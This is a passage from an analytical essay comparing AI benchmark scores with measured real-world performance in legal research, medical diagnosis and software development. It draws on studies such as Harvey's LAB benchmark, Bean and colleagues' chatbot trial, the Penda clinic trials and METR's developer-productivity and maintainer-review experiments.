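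Legal publishers tried to reduce hallucinations with retrieval-augmented generation. Their research tools first search a database of real cases, and a model then writes an answer from the results. Magesh and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, tested leading products of this kind. The tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The team counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it.

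The tools did better than GPT-4 did without a database, so searching real cases helped. But a tool can still find the wrong case or describe a case incorrectly. The test included some questions with false premises, which probably made the error rates higher than in ordinary use. The products have changed a great deal since then, so these rates can't be used to judge the current versions.

Most lawyers who use AI check and rewrite its output, and randomised trials have measured how much AI helps them. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave law students realistic tasks to do with or without GPT-4, then graded the work blind. Students with GPT-4 were much faster on every kind of task, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and not consistently. One would expect a much larger benefit from a model that scored in the top tenth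 of test takers. Where quality did improve, the weakest students gained the most.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), by Schwarcz and colleagues, reports another trial with newer systems. Students did six tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI (a tool that searches legal sources) or with no AI. This time both systems improved quality significantly. Productivity rose significantly on five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by about 38% to 115% with Vincent AI. Students using o1-preview included some invented material in their work, while those using Vincent AI included about as much invented material as students without AI.

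The exam result was therefore a fair sign that such models would be useful to lawyers, but it did not predict well how much they would improve the work at first. The trials tested students, so the gains may differ for experienced lawyers.

### Whole legal tasks in 2026

In May 2026 Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, released the Legal Agent Benchmark. It has more than 1,200 tasks from 24 practice areas, and experts wrote over 75,000 criteria for grading them. In one task, the model gets the contracts and an internal memo from a company acquisition and must write a report on the clauses that restrict a change of control or the transfer of a contract.

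A model passes a task in Harvey's LAB benchmark only if its work meets every criterion. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB, an Open-Source Long-Horizon Benchmark* (2026) explains that a memo catching eight of ten serious risks in a deal is not 80% useful, because one missed risk could ruin the deal.

Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) applied this rule in an independent test of 44 models on 120 private tasks. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but passed only 27.1% of the tasks.

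Some arithmetic helps reconcile the two figures. Harvey's public tasks have about 62 criteria each. A model that met each criterion with probability 0.963, independently of the others, would meet all 62 about 10% of the time (0.963⁶²). Gemini 4 Argon passed more than 10% of tasks, perhaps because its mistakes cluster in the harder ones. To pass 80% of tasks under the same assumption, a model would have to meet about 99.6% of the criteria.

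The rule also magnifies grading errors. The graders are AI models, and if a grader wrongly failed 1 in every 100 criteria at random, even perfect work would pass only about 54% of the time. An earlier version of the private tasks contained 17 criteria that no model could have met. Neither the 27.1% nor the 96.3% has a human baseline, so we can't tell whether a good junior lawyer would pass a quarter of these tasks or nearly all of them.

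Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds a check for hallucinations and gives no credit for any response that contains a serious one. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, which has a built-in legal search index, leads with a score of 20.8% and averages 0.03 serious hallucinations per task. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met more criteria (96.0% compared with 94.4%) but averages 1.68 serious hallucinations per task and scores only 8.9%. A firm that chose between them by the share of criteria met would have picked the model that hallucinates far more.

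Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported lower scores for July, when the best model passed 14.2% of tasks and 13 of 28 models passed none. The rise since then doesn't measure progress, because both the tasks and the scoring have changed.

LegalBench, an older benchmark, is closer to the multiple-choice half of the bar exam. It consists of short legal reasoning tasks, and the top score in Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026) is 88.6%. The table shows five models that Vals AI tested on both benchmarks.

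| Model | LegalBench (%) | Harvey tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.0 | 12.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 86.2 | 12.9 |
| GLM 5.3 | 84.8 | 14.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 84.4 | 18.3 |

The same model comes first on both, but the other four are in reverse order. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, and with only 120 tasks, differences of a few points on the Harvey benchmark could be due to chance. Another company's results, Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, show larger gaps. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both score 86.97% on LegalBench, but Claude Opus 5 passed 17.8% of Mercor's tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 2.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 87.4% on LegalBench, passed 0.1%. Among leading models, LegalBench scores are poor predictors of rank on long legal tasks.

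Whether LegalBench overestimated the level of performance depends on how one judges success. Gemini 4 Argon's score of 88.3% was about 61 points higher than the share of tasks it passed and 8 points lower than the share of criteria it met. A lawyer who plans to revise a draft may care more about the criteria, while one who wants to send it straight to a client needs the whole task to be right.

### Sources, checking and the client

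The performance test forecast one part of legal work well, namely working from supplied documents. GPT-4 surprised its testers by working properly from a supplied file, and leading models now meet more than nine in ten criteria on the Harvey tasks, which use much larger sets of documents. As in the performance test, the models worked only from what they were given, because Vals AI turned off internet access.

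So neither test measures how well a model finds the law on its own. Harvey has a separate benchmark for case-law research, but its partner Snorkel AI says it picks problems that today's leading models can't solve. Low scores on that benchmark would be weak evidence of how well models do ordinary research, as with Bowman's example of a test made from one model's mistakes.

Software can do only some of the steps in checking a source. Hicks, who writes for a non-profit that runs a free archive of court records, explains that a lookup tool can catch a case that doesn't exist. A citator, which tracks how later courts have treated a decision, can catch one that a higher court has overturned. But someone still has to read the case to see whether it supports the argument. Bar exam candidates can skip most of this checking because the examiners have already chosen the cases in the exam's library.

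Knowing the client is even further from what the exam tests. Like a medical exam question, a bar exam question supplies the relevant facts, while a real client may leave out the most important one. The lawyer also has to know what the client could bear to lose. Hicks reports that in Harvey's tests of AI-written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Such a brief can cite only real cases, so a court may not notice the problem, and Charlotin's database wouldn't record it.

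Models are also weak at local knowledge. Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested how well 23 models could guide people with everyday legal problems. The models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local services and did better at explaining the law, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026). The Uniform Bar Exam doesn't test whether a candidate can make such referrals, but a tenant facing eviction may need the phone number of a nearby legal aid office more than an explanation of housing law.

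## Medical exam scores and the care of patients

IBM's Watson computer system beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM went on to sell hospitals a product called Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. In 2018 the medical news site STAT described internal IBM slides from the previous year. The slides contained "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", according to *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018). Healthcare Dive reports that a doctor at a Florida hospital told IBM the hospital had bought the product for marketing and couldn't use it for most cases.

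IBM called the account inaccurate and out of date. It said that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products, which had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients, and that it had released 11 updates in a year. According to the reports, no patients were harmed.

The quiz win is a weak test of whether skill at one task carries over to another, because the system that gave the bad cancer advice wasn't the one that had won on television. IBM researchers and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center had trained the cancer product on hypothetical cases.

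### Licensing exam scores, 2022 to 2026

A language model will answer questions on any medical subject, unlike the programs that read medical images, so researchers test it much as medical schools test students. The usual benchmark is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam. A typical question describes a patient's symptoms, examination findings and laboratory values, then asks for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. A passing score is about 60%.

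| Date | System | MedQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Flan-PaLM (Google) | 67.6 |
| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 (Google) | 86.5 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 with Microsoft's Medprompt | 90.2 |
| April 2024 | Med-Gemini (Google) | 91.1 |
| November 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96.0 |
| September 2026 | Darwin (OpenEvidence) | 100 |

The first five scores come from papers by Google and Microsoft researchers. The last comes from Bruce (2026), *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. Before Flan-PaLM, the best score was about 50%, so models went from failing to nearly perfect in two years.

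Clinicians who rechecked MedQA's questions for Google's Med-Gemini team judged 7.4% unfit for use because the question lacked key information, the stored answer was wrong or several answers were defensible. A perfect score is therefore slightly odd, since a model that matches the original answer key on every question must reproduce some of its mistakes. The testers may have corrected the key first, but MedQA is now saturated either way.

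The exam also leaves out much of a doctor's work, such as interviewing and examining the patient, choosing the right tests and writing up the findings in medical language. The question supplies the results of that work, and the correct answer is always among the options. Several research teams have removed some of this help to see how much the score depends on it.

### Asking for information

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on the hospital records of 2,400 real patients with abdominal pain. Each patient had one of four common conditions, such as appendicitis or pancreatitis. The model started with the patient's history and had to request any physical examination, laboratory tests or scans before giving a diagnosis.

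Privacy rules barred the team from sending the records to commercial servers, so it tested only open models that it could run itself. These were Llama 2, which Meta had released in 2023, and models derived from it. When the models got all the information at once, the best of them was right 73% of the time, compared with 89% for doctors. When they had to ask for the information, they were right about half the time. They often failed to request the tests that guidelines call for, and changing only the order of the information could change the diagnosis.

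These models were well behind GPT-4 at the time, so we can't infer from the study how the best systems of 2024 would have done. The study does show that gathering information was a separate source of error, because the same models were less accurate on the same patients when they had to gather it themselves.

CRAFT-MD tested how well GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models could diagnose simulated patients through conversation. According to Harvard Medical School, whose researchers led the work with colleagues at Stanford, the team used 2,000 written cases from primary care and 12 specialties. One AI model played the patient and answered questions in everyday language, the model under test tried to reach a diagnosis, and another AI model graded it. Human experts then reviewed the results.

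GPT-4 was right 82% of the time when it read a case summary and chose from a list of answers. Without the list it was right 49% of the time, and when it also had to interview a simulated patient, 26%. The study's senior author, Pranav Rajpurkar, said the models struggle with "the basic back-and-forth of a doctor's visit", and the interview did lower accuracy by 23 points. But removing the answer options had already lowered it by 33 points, so a forecast based on multiple-choice scores would have been far too high even for a model that only reads complete case notes.

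### Members of the public with a chatbot

Patients already take their symptoms to chatbots. About one in six American adults asks one for health information at least once a month, and some people in health care have proposed chatbots as a "new front door" to it. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), tested whether they help. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks described earlier.)

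Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common problems, such as gallstones, pneumonia and a sudden bleed around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed which of five options, ranging from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, was the right course of action. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine they were the patient. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind that choice. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they normally used at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group produced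 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Share of responses (%) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model mentions one while talking to a person | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Person names one in the final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
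| Person picks the right course of action | under 44.2 | under 44.2 | under 44.2 |

The chatbot users' score of 34% was not an improvement, because people in the control group, who had no chatbot, were more likely to name a relevant condition. Their odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 33% of chatbot users succeeded, the control figure would be about 46%. People in the control group were also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions. The groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action. Overall, 43% of people chose correctly, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

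The table shows two separate losses. The models mentioned a relevant condition much less often in conversation than when they saw the whole scenario, probably because people didn't tell them enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person mentioned further symptoms later.

The second loss came after the model had given a useful answer. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. That is only slightly better than picking at random from the model's suggestions.

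The models made mistakes too. One gave a user part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, recommended calling Australia's emergency number. Two users gave similar descriptions of a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only one had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of a brain bleed, so the other's omission may partly explain the different advice.

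The gap between 95% and 34.5% probably exaggerates how much the conversation reduced accuracy. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so a model that listed five possibilities had a much better chance than a person who listed one. The course of action is a fairer comparison because everyone chose exactly one. The models on their own chose correctly 56.3% of the time, and their users did so at least 12 percentage points less often. The models were therefore much worse at deciding what a patient should do than at naming what might be wrong, which would have been hard to predict from a high exam score.

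### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues also gave the same three models 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios, to check whether exam questions could have predicted these results. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

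The exam scores also failed to predict which scenarios would go badly, since the two sets of results were largely uncorrelated. That finding is less secure, because the number of MedQA questions per scenario ranged from 40 down to six, and a score based on six questions is mostly noise. The study also provides little evidence about forecasts of how models rank, because it tested only three. Command R+ did worst at naming conditions on its own and best in conversation, though the margins of error in conversation are about six points either way.

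Simulated patients overestimated how well real participants would do, even though they hold a conversation, unlike an exam. The team replaced each person with GPT-4o and told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, using instructions adapted from CRAFT-MD. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants.

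The simulated patients were also much too consistent. The researchers ran ten conversations for each combination of model and scenario, and in 26 of the 30 combinations the simulated patients chose the right course of action in either all ten or none. Real people given the same scenario differ in what they notice, what they bother to type and which suggestion they believe, but a single model restating the scenario in plain language does not vary in these ways. Some human participants asked only narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one held back information on purpose to test the chatbot.

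Differences between scenarios hardly carried over from simulated patients to real users. When simulated patients did ten points better on one scenario than on another, real users of GPT-4o did only about three points better at choosing a course of action. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. CRAFT-MD simulated its patients in the same way, so its results are also a weaker forecast and could easily be too optimistic about how the same models would do with real patients.

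Even people with medical training can fail to make good use of a model's answers. In a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about written cases than doctors without it, although GPT-4 alone did better than both groups.

Participants in the Oxford-led study were healthy people paid £2.25 to do an online task. Someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or might panic and describe them worse.

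### Doctors and models on the same simulated cases

Microsoft got much better results in a test that also makes the model ask for its information. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which uses 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published as puzzles for doctors between 2017 and 2025. The doctor or model first sees two or three sentences, for example that a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever and isn't getting enough oxygen. The doctor or model can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

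A second model acts as a gatekeeper. It holds the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. If the player orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. In early trials it replied "not available", which gave away that the test was off track. A third model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counts as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the right diagnosis.

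Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a harness that can run on different models. The model plays five doctors in turn. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests and one checks the others' work.

The journal *Science* published the main results in October 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*, gives the figures.

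| Share of correct diagnoses (%) | 304 journal cases | 325 emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83.2 | 80.3 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9 | – |
| Physicians | 36.1 | 46.8 |

On the journal cases, the physicians could use reference works and the internet. Without these resources, they scored 22.3%. The five-doctor arrangement added only about four points, so most of the system's lead comes from GPT-5 itself.

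So a model that does well on exams can also do well when it has to decide what to ask, and changing the task lowered the doctors' scores far more than the model's. The comparison favors the model in some ways, though. The physicians were generalists working alone, and a hospital would normally send many of the journal cases to specialists or a team. The physicians also diagnosed only 46.8% of the emergency cases correctly. Doctors seem unlikely to misdiagnose more than half of ordinary emergency patients, so the simulation probably made their work harder than usual. They could not see or touch the patient, and emergency doctors often need to decide who must stay in hospital rather than name the exact disease.

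The journal cases included only ill patients, so they can't show how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. A family doctor sees many people whose symptoms turn out to be harmless. The title of Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), implies a much broader ability than the simulation measured.

Without a budget, the system ordered about $5,431 worth of tests and visits per case, compared with $4,725 for physicians. With a strict budget, its cost fell to $1,303 and its accuracy to 79.6%, still more than twice the physicians' accuracy.

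The emergency cases came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of emergency visits, according to 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). Hager and colleagues used patients from the same family of databases, which holds records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. On four common conditions, Llama 2 and its relatives were right about half the time when they had to ask for information, while MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time on a wider range of conditions. The cases and scoring differ, so the 30-point difference is only a rough guide to the improvement, but Hager's result would have been a bad forecast of how models performed two years later.

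GPT-4o was tested in both Microsoft's study and Bean's. In Microsoft's first round, in 2025, it diagnosed 49.3% of the journal cases correctly, compared with 20% for physicians without references. Yet people who used it in Bean's British experiment did no better than people with a search engine. Both tasks involve collecting information through conversation, but Microsoft's gatekeeper had the whole case, replied in clinical language and answered every specific question properly. Microsoft's test also didn't require anyone to understand the diagnosis or decide whether to believe it.

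A planned study at Beth Israel should show how well MAI-DxO works with patients who give incomplete answers. Patients will talk to the system while receiving their usual care, and researchers will compare its conclusions with the doctors'. Microsoft has not given a start date, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

Another team has already tested OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, on real records from that hospital's emergency department. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) explains that the researchers asked for a diagnosis at three moments, from the patient's arrival to admission. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that o1 was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. There were only 76 cases, so that lead amounts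 to about nine patients. The model diagnosed past cases and had no part in treating the patients.

### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has used a language model in routine care since 2024. Its patients usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship. During the visit, Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks the officer's notes for mistakes.

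The arrangement avoids one difficulty in Bean's experiment. A trained person writes the notes and the model gets them automatically, so the patient doesn't need to know which symptoms matter. But the officer still has to decide whether to follow the advice.

The first version worked only when the officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. Penda's own staff checked 100 of the tool's early responses and found none unsafe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a review of 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics in mid-2024. The clinics were apparently Penda's. In this review, however, a panel of physicians found actively harmful advice in 7.8% of visits, and more than half of those recommendations (67 of 115) ended up in the final notes. The tool completely removed a risk in the officer's original notes in 118 visits (8.0%),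 which was more often than its harmful advice reached the final notes.

If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers must have used different standards or looked at quite different cases. The panel also found that the advice followed local guidelines in 99% of visits, so following them was a poor sign of safety.

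Penda redesigned the tool in January 2025. It now runs in the background and shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Officers must read a red warning before they continue, though they can still reject it. The team had to adjust the design repeatedly. Early on, the tool showed too many red warnings because officers hadn't written down a full medical history, and officers were likely to start ignoring the warnings. Warnings shown only when the patient was leaving for the laboratory or pharmacy came too late, because the officer had often explained the plan by then.

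*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the new version. Most of the researchers came from Penda and OpenAI. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers with the tool. The paper's other figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 34% of the rated visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 55% and 48%. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

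Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it was fast. Reasoning models do better on difficult health questions, but they take longer, and advice is useless once the officer has moved on. Someone who picked a model by exam score alone might have chosen one too slow for the job.

A randomised trial then ran from April to July 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. The model was again GPT-4o (Michigan Public, 2026). A panel of experts judged the main outcome, treatment failure.

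Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. These raw figures are misleading because the two groups of officers saw unequal shares of the patients at some clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 329 of the 353 patients. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures to one more, which rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

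The notes improved much more clearly. Officers with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. But reviewers judged only the written notes, and a tool that prompts fuller notes can raise these ratings without changing the care. Officers with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly or diagnosing high blood pressure, though their patients spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics.

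Most primary care patients recover whatever the officer does, and only about 2% had a treatment failure in either group, so even excellent advice could have helped few patients. The researchers considered extending the trial to look for differences in deaths and hospital admissions, but dropped the idea because it would have needed more than 100,000 patients.

Like the British participants, officers also failed to use much of the useful information they received. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts thought the officer's decision to follow or reject it was justified in just 28.4%.

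Korom and colleagues argue that the main obstacle in medical AI is now the gap between what models can do and how clinics use them, rather than the quality of the models. The trial supports this only in part. Better use of the tool might have prevented more failures, but when 98% of a clinic's patients do well, no model can improve that figure by much.

### The age of the models

Medical studies take a long time to run and publish, so Bowman's complaint about research on outdated models applies to all of these.

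| Study | Main model | Model released | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hager and colleagues | Llama 2 | July 2023 | July 2024 |
| CRAFT-MD | GPT-4 | March 2023 | January 2025 |
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o | May 2024 | February 2026 |
| Boston emergency records | o1 | Late 2024 | April 2026 |
| Penda trial | GPT-4o | May 2024 | June 2026 |
| MAI-DxO in *Science* | GPT-5 | August 2025 | October 2026 |

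The worst results for diagnosis by a model alone come from the oldest models, and the best from the newest. Age is a reasonable explanation for much of that difference, since newer models also did better within Microsoft's test. Age can't explain why the same model, GPT-4o, helped Kenyan clinical officers write better treatment plans but gave the British public no advantage over a search engine. The two studies differed in who used the model and how it received information.

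Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether their users will do better. A model that asks better questions, a skill Microsoft's test rewards, could recover much of what people leave out. Better questions would help less with the second loss, because people who can't tell the right suggestion from the wrong ones may still choose badly from a better list. A model could help there by offering one clear recommendation, but the person would then depend entirely on that recommendation being right, and the models of 2024 chose the right course of action only 56% of the time.

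## Coding tests and software development

Researchers can test software work more realistically than medical care because they can give a model a real bug report and then run the repaired program. SWE-bench Verified does this with 500 problems from public software projects. Each problem was real work that someone had completed, so a high score looked like a good forecast of how much AI would help programmers.

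### From bug report to score

Open-source projects keep their code in a public repository, usually on the website GitHub. Anyone can report a bug or request a feature by opening an issue, or propose a change to the code by opening a pull request. The project's maintainers review the change and either ask for revisions or merge it into the main code.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark works. Each problem is a resolved issue from one of 12 Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. A program then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second checks that everything else still works. The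 patch has to pass every test in both sets.

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many unfair problems. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a problem, and in August 2024 released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that the leading models of early 2025 scored 40% to 52% on it. By February 2026 the top score was 80.9%.

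Tests catch only the mistakes that the people who wrote them thought of. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of seaborn, a charting library that mishandled missing values when fitting a curve to pairs of numbers. The tests covered only pairs with both numbers missing, so a patch could pass without handling pairs with one number missing.

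A maintainer also cares whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. Because success is judged differently, getting a patch merged is a new task relative to the benchmark, even when the issue and the code are the same.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of whether AI tools save developers time (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 developers worked on mature projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

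Each developer listed real issues that needed work and forecast how long each one would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that issue. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, most chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

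| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the work | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken about 119 minutes with it, while the developers believed it had taken 80. The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could be very small, but the experts' forecasts are far outside that range. The raw averages differ by more, 34%, because the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this difference in difficulty.

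The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also had unwritten knowledge of their projects that the AI didn't use. Becker and colleagues think the size of the projects and the developers' familiarity with the code both contributed to the slowdown, and say people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code could still see a large speedup. Earlier experiments with artificial tasks had found speedups of 21% and 56%.

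The experts didn't base their forecasts on SWE-bench alone, so the trial isn't a pure test of what SWE-bench scores could predict. Its outcome was also further from what the benchmark measures than a maintainer's decision is, because a person worked with the model and success meant saving that person time. A model that solves half of all issues can easily slow a developer down if the developer has to find out which ones it solved.

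### A second trial that developers avoided

METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the results in February and gave reasons not to trust them. When the original developers could use AI, their tasks took an estimated 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers' tasks took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include zero change.

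The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding issues that would take AI two hours but the developer 20. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that probably gained most from AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have deterred people.

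Timing the work had become harder as well. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, or did something unrelated while an agent worked, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence about the size of the speedup. It thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the true effect is probably larger than the raw figures. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, gives this some support. It estimated a speedup of 6% over the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the missing tasks were mostly ones that developers expected AI to shorten substantially, their absence lowered the average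 speedup.

METR's view of the direction also relies on developers' own reports, which the first trial had shown could be badly wrong on this point. The developers' refusal to work without AI is harder to dismiss, because they gave up paid work. But some developers in the first trial said AI made the work take less effort, and people may refuse to give up a tool for that reason even if it saves them no time.

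One way to avoid the problem is to let everyone use AI and vary the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot from November, people spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains a model. Those using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what users of its older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

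### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR published a more direct check of SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's projects, reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of its 500 issues. They decided whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes. The patches came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude 4.5 Sonnet. METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches were from AI.

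Maintainers are inconsistent, so METR measured how often they reject good work. It mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the issues, for example, its adjusted score is 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the automated tests.

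METR reports an average gap between test scores and merge rates of 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. The average rates follow from these two figures. If *a* is the average share of issues on which a model passes the tests and *m* the share on which maintainers would merge its patch, then

a − m = 34.9 and a − m/0.68 = 24.2.

Subtracting the second from the first gives m/0.68 − m = 10.7, so m is about 23 and a is about 58.

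| | Passes the tests (%) | Maintainer would merge (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 57.6 | 22.7 | 34.9 |
| After adjustment | 57.6 | 33.4 | 24.2 |

A level forecast from the test score would therefore have been about 24 points too high. METR's margin of error for the gap is about plus or minus five points, but this assumes that the 68% acceptance rate for human patches is exact. That rate is based on only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

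The maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests mainly because they didn't properly fix the issue, broke other code, or were badly written or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches to be faulty. They accepted hardly more patches from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of Claude 4 Opus's failures were only in code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved on code quality.

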